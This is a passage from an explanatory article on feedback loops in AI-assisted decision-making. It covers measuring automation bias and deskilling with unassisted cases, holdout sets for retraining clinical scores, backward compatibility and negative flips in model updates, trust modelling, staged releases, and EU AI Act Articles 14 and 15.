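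The design that produces the best decisions now may not teach people the most. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* tested a system that chose a type of help for each decision. Giving people an explanation without a recommendation led to more over-reliance than the other types of help. Yet people with a low need for cognition learned more from a version of the system that often used such explanations. They may have thought carefully about the explanations and still been misled by the wrong ones, so over-reliance doesn't always mean that someone has stopped thinking.

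## How can a loop be tested and kept stable?

Researchers tested most of these designs in a single session with a model that didn't change. Even if a design works well in one session, the loop can still get worse over the years.

Suppose the models at two hospitals both overstate patients' risk by 10 percentage points. Doctors using them record risks that are 9.8 points too high at the first hospital and 10.2 points too high at the second. Testing the models alone would show no difference between the hospitals, and neither would testing one round of decisions with a margin of error of half a point. But if each hospital keeps retraining on its doctors' records and the error changes by the same proportion each time, after 30 new versions the overstatement is about 5 points at the first hospital and 18 at the second. A hospital must keep measuring after release to find out whether its loop shrinks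 or amplifies errors.

### Four things to record

For each case, an organisation can record the person's first answer, the AI's advice, the final answer and the verified outcome. Each comparison between them measures something different:

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| First answer and outcome | The person's accuracy before advice |
| Advice and outcome | The AI's accuracy |
| First answer and final answer | How often advice changes decisions |
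| Final answer and outcome | The accuracy of the result |

The organisation also has to choose which outcomes to verify. If a hospital takes biopsies only of growths that the doctor or the AI flagged, it never learns about the ones they both missed. Following up a random share of all patients, flagged or not, would reveal some of the missed growths.

The answers people give before seeing advice are an imperfect measure of their unaided skill, because people who know that advice is coming may try less hard. Some cases therefore need to be given without advice.

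### What unassisted cases reveal

Suppose doctors at a hospital judge 10,000 scans a year, choosing between two possible answers for each, with advice from an AI that is right 85% of the time. The hospital hides the advice on a random 5% of scans. In the first year, doctors accept 95% of right advice and reject 40% of wrong advice. By the third year, they accept 99% of right advice and reject only 10% of wrong advice, and their unaided accuracy has fallen by 8 percentage points.

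| | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 89.8% | 97.7% |
| Accuracy with advice | 86.8% | 85.7% |
| Accuracy without advice | 80% | 72% |

As in the earlier example, agreement rises while accuracy with advice falls by only about 1 point, a drop the hospital could easily mistake for chance. The decline in skill is much clearer in the 500 scans a year read without advice, where accuracy falls by 8 points, with a margin of error of about 5 points. With only 100 such scans a year, the margin would be about 12 points, and the hospital could miss the decline.

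The hospital also has to compare the doctors' unassisted accuracy with its earlier level. The gap between accuracy with and without advice doubles from about 7 points to 14 because the doctors have become worse without the AI, which has not changed. The hospital could mistake this wider gap for the AI becoming twice as useful. If the doctors also read a fixed set of archived scans each year, the hospital can check that the decline is not due to harder new scans.

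In this example, withholding helpful advice leads to about 34 extra errors in the first year and 68 in the third, so the measurement becomes more harmful as doctors come to depend on the AI. The hospital could reduce the harm by having a second doctor read the unassisted scans. For most of these scans, it could also show the advice after the doctor has recorded an answer but before anyone acts on it. If doctors don't know in advance whether advice will follow, they have more reason to take their first answer seriously.

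### Data for the next version

Delaying advice is enough to measure a doctor's skill, but it doesn't show what would have happened to the patient without the advice. To find that out, *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes withholding a risk score for a random group of patients and training the next version only on data from those patients.

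One example is pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. A score called ASPRE helps doctors decide who should take aspirin, which lowers the risk of pre-eclampsia but carries a slight risk of its own. Refitting the score to the outcomes of women whose doctors used it would make high-risk women who took aspirin look safer than they were. In the holdout group, doctors follow the best practice available without a score. Developers can't replace this group with women who had a score but no treatment, since their doctors probably had reasons to think they were at lower risk.

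The holdout group must be just large enough to train an accurate model. Suppose 100,000 patients need a score and n of them are in the holdout group. Each patient in the group suffers 1 unit of harm, and errors in the new score cause each of the others 10/n units. Total harm is lowest when the holdout group has 1,000 patients.

| Holdout group | Cost to the group | Cost of errors to everyone else | Total |
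|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 9,990 | 10,090 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 990 | 1,990 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 90 | 10,090 |

Under more general assumptions, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that the total cost can grow as slowly as the population to the power of 2/3. With 1,000 times as many patients, the total cost is 100 times as large, so the cost per patient falls by 90%. Holdout groups are therefore easier to justify for a score used nationally than for one used in a single clinic.

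Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that avoiding a holdout group can be the less ethical choice, because the alternatives make the score inaccurate for everyone. Their argument concerns total harm, but a woman who develops pre-eclampsia without a score gains nothing from better scores for later patients. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) is more cautious, concluding that whether a holdout group is ethical depends on the setting, and that better scores may not justify one, particularly without informed consent. It adds that a holdout group may still be the only workable way to update the scores if nobody records how doctors responded to them.

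Recording treatments can therefore spare some patients from a holdout group. In the earlier intensive care example, 30 of 100 flagged patients died after doctors acted on the warnings. If developers know that the treatment prevents a quarter of deaths, they can estimate that 30/0.75, or 40, would have died without it. If they wrongly believe that it prevents only a tenth, they will estimate about 33. The correction depends on a good estimate of the treatment's effect, which usually requires a randomised trial.

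When the training labels are people's judgements instead of outcomes, developers need to mark the judgements people made after seeing the AI's advice. They can then exclude those labels or have someone who has not seen the advice check them. Otherwise the next version partly learns from its predecessor's advice, which is like counting repeated reports as new evidence.

### When a better model makes the team worse

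Even an update trained on good data can disrupt the people who use it. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor who uses an AI that is 95% accurate and has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients, and the doctor keeps trusting its advice on them because the old version was reliable there.

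One experiment used a game in which online workers decided whether objects were defective. An AI called Marvin recommended answers and was right 80% of the time at first. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. Workers could also have the correct answer computed for them, which earned nothing. Always accepting Marvin's answer earned nothing on average, so to make money, workers had to learn where Marvin made mistakes, such as on blue squares.

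After 75 of the 150 rounds, some workers got an updated AI adviser that was right 85% of the time. These workers did better than those who had no update, as long as the new version made no new errors. When it made errors on kinds of object that the old version had got right, they did worse, because they had to relearn when to trust it.

Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score:

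compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version gets right

Suppose a worker has learned exactly where the old version fails. For 100 objects, the earnings would be:

| | Old version | Update with no new errors | Update with only new errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 80 | 85 | 85 |
| Compatibility | – | 80/80 = 1 | 65/80 = 0.81 |
| Earnings with old habits | $3.20 | $3.20 | $0.20 |
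| Earnings after relearning | $3.20 | $3.40 | $3.40 |

With the incompatible update, a worker loses 3 cents per round until they relearn, then gains 0.2 cents per round. The loss from each round of relearning therefore takes 15 later rounds to recover. If the developer releases another incompatible version before the worker has recovered these losses, the worker may never benefit from the improvements.

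The large penalty for errors makes this example extreme, but other features of the game made relearning easier than it would be in a real workplace. Marvin's errors followed a simple rule, and workers saw the result of each decision immediately, whereas a doctor might wait months to learn that a patient returned to hospital.

Ordinary retraining often produces models that make errors on cases the old model got right. When Bansal and colleagues replaced models trained on 200 examples with ones trained on 5,000, the new models were better at predicting reoffending, loan defaults and hospital deaths. But their compatibility, the share of the old models' correct predictions that the new models also got right, ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. Adding a training penalty for errors on those cases raised compatibility. Accuracy fell little at first, but it fell more when compatibility was pushed very high.

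Language models have the same problem. Sheng and Lu (2026) studied "negative flips", cases that an old version gets right and a new one gets wrong, in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. For example, the model Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, while Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. For each of five updates to small open models, the researchers analysed 43 to 125 programming problems that the old version had solved. Each new version failed on 10 to 17 of them. The compatibility score is 1 minus the negative flip rate, so it was somewhere between 0.60 and 0.92.

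*MUSCLE* (2024) reported that some language model updates had negative flip rates (the share of cases where the new version does worse than the old one) above 60%, although its summarisation tests used a score that registers even small changes. Updates with smaller performance gains tended to cause more negative flips, so they may disrupt users the most.

Warning users about the cases most likely to flip would help, but Sheng and Lu found no warning sign that worked best for every task and update. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler maths, while comparisons between the two versions helped more often on harder maths and code. They also showed that software could send risky cases back to the old version, though only as a proof of concept.

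None of these language model tests involved human users, so they do not show how much the new errors would harm decisions. A developer with good records could estimate this by running both versions of the model on past cases and counting the new errors in the kinds of cases where people usually accept its advice.

### Modelling a person who changes

Control theory, the study of how to steer systems that change over time, offers a way to plan for people's reactions. It describes a system by its state, meaning the quantities that affect what happens next. For an AI adviser, these can include the user's trust. A simple model might be:

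next trust = 0.9 × current trust + 0.1 × share of recent advice that seemed right

If the AI is right 90% of the time and the user notices half of its errors, its advice seems right 95% of the time, and trust settles at 95%. If a fault then reduces the AI's accuracy to 50%, its advice still seems right 75% of the time. Seven rounds later, trust is still about 85%. In this model, helping the user notice more errors would lower excessive trust and speed up the response to a fault.

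*A Framework for Effective AI Recommendations in Cyber-Physical-Human Systems* (Dave, Bang and Malikopoulos, 2024) develops a more general version in which the AI cannot observe the person's state and has to estimate it from their behaviour. In its simulation, a factory operator could run a machine, inspect it, or make a small or major repair. When motivated, the operator followed most advice but ignored recommendations for small repairs. After making a major repair, the operator lost motivation and almost always ignored the next recommendation.

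Over 20 steps, an adviser that allowed for this behaviour scored an average of 14.47, compared with 0.73 for one that assumed the operator would always comply. If the operator had always complied, the second adviser would have scored 26.49. With a different set of rewards, the two advisers scored about the same (38.07 and 38.01), so modelling the operator does not always help.

It also requires a lot of data. The adviser learned from 10,000 simulated runs of 50 decisions each, far more than most organisations could collect about one employee. It had to see every action and its result, and the theory assumes that the person has no information that the AI lacks. That assumption would not hold at the child welfare hotline, where staff heard the caller's account. The study did not test the adviser on real people, whose reactions may not follow a fixed rule.

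Such an adviser may recommend only what a person will accept. It should therefore also record the action it rates best, so that an auditor can see how often its recommendation differs from that action.

### Simulation and staged release

Before release, developers can simulate many rounds of advice, decisions and retraining. They can start with acceptance rates from earlier experiments, then vary them to see when errors begin to grow. The results depend on these assumptions, as they did in the hospital simulations by Vaid and colleagues, so simulation is most useful for finding which quantities to measure in real use.

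A staged release can measure how much predictions affect outcomes. In the earlier lending example, each percentage point of predicted risk added e points to the default rate, and retraining settled only if e was between −1 and 1. Suppose the bank first introduces an update at a random half of its branches, and the update raises the predicted risk for similar borrowers by 2 points. If the default rate at those branches becomes 1 point higher than at the others, e is about 0.5.

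With 50,000 borrowers in each half and default rates near 20%, the margin of error on e would be about 0.25, ignoring other differences between branches, so the bank could be fairly confident that its predictions would settle. With 5,000 borrowers in each half, e could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 1.3, and the bank could not rule out that its errors would grow. Fu and colleagues used the changes to Zillow's algorithm in a similar way.

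The bank should assign whole branches to the update, not individual loans, so that staff don't carry habits from one group of cases to the other. That could have happened in the trial by Grimon and Mills. Each stage also has to last long enough for the loop to take effect. A fall in checking might show up within a few weeks, but defaults can take years. The bank can decide in advance which results would make it stop the release, such as a large drop in staff's accuracy without the AI, and keep the old version available.

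### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" AI, which includes many systems used in hiring, lending, courts and medical devices. Two of its articles deal directly with these loops.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people responsible can oversee them effectively, override them and "remain aware" of automation bias. It does not limit how often those people may accept wrong advice. Awareness may not be enough, since wrong advice misled even the trained physicians in Qazi's study. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the law's division of responsibility between providers and the organisations using their systems does not match the causes of automation bias. For instance, a provider can design a clear warning, but an employer decides how much time staff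 have to read it.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. They must also address any such feedback loops. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* gives the example of a hiring system that is biased against a group and then learns from its own outputs.

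It is unclear whether the wording covers a model that doesn't change while in use but that its developer replaces every year with a version trained on new records. The loop is the same, but the system arguably does not "continue to learn". A broader rule in the same article might still apply, because it requires systems to be resilient to errors that arise from their interaction with people.

Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both, along with the other main rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards are ready. Systems released before the relevant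 date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The European Union also extended an exception that lets organisations process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, when they need it to detect and correct bias. The new text mentions cases in which outputs influence later inputs, but it does not require those organisations to look for bias.

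Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* suggests evidence of compliance with Article 15, such as documented error rates and reports of tests under difficult conditions. To show that it had dealt with a feedback loop, a provider could add records of which training labels came from assisted decisions, results from unassisted cases, and counts of new errors after each update. For Article 14, the provider could show how often reviewers in realistic tests caught wrong advice and how often they rejected correct advice. The law does not specifically require these measurements. The Commission must publish guidance on how to monitor systems after release, including a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.
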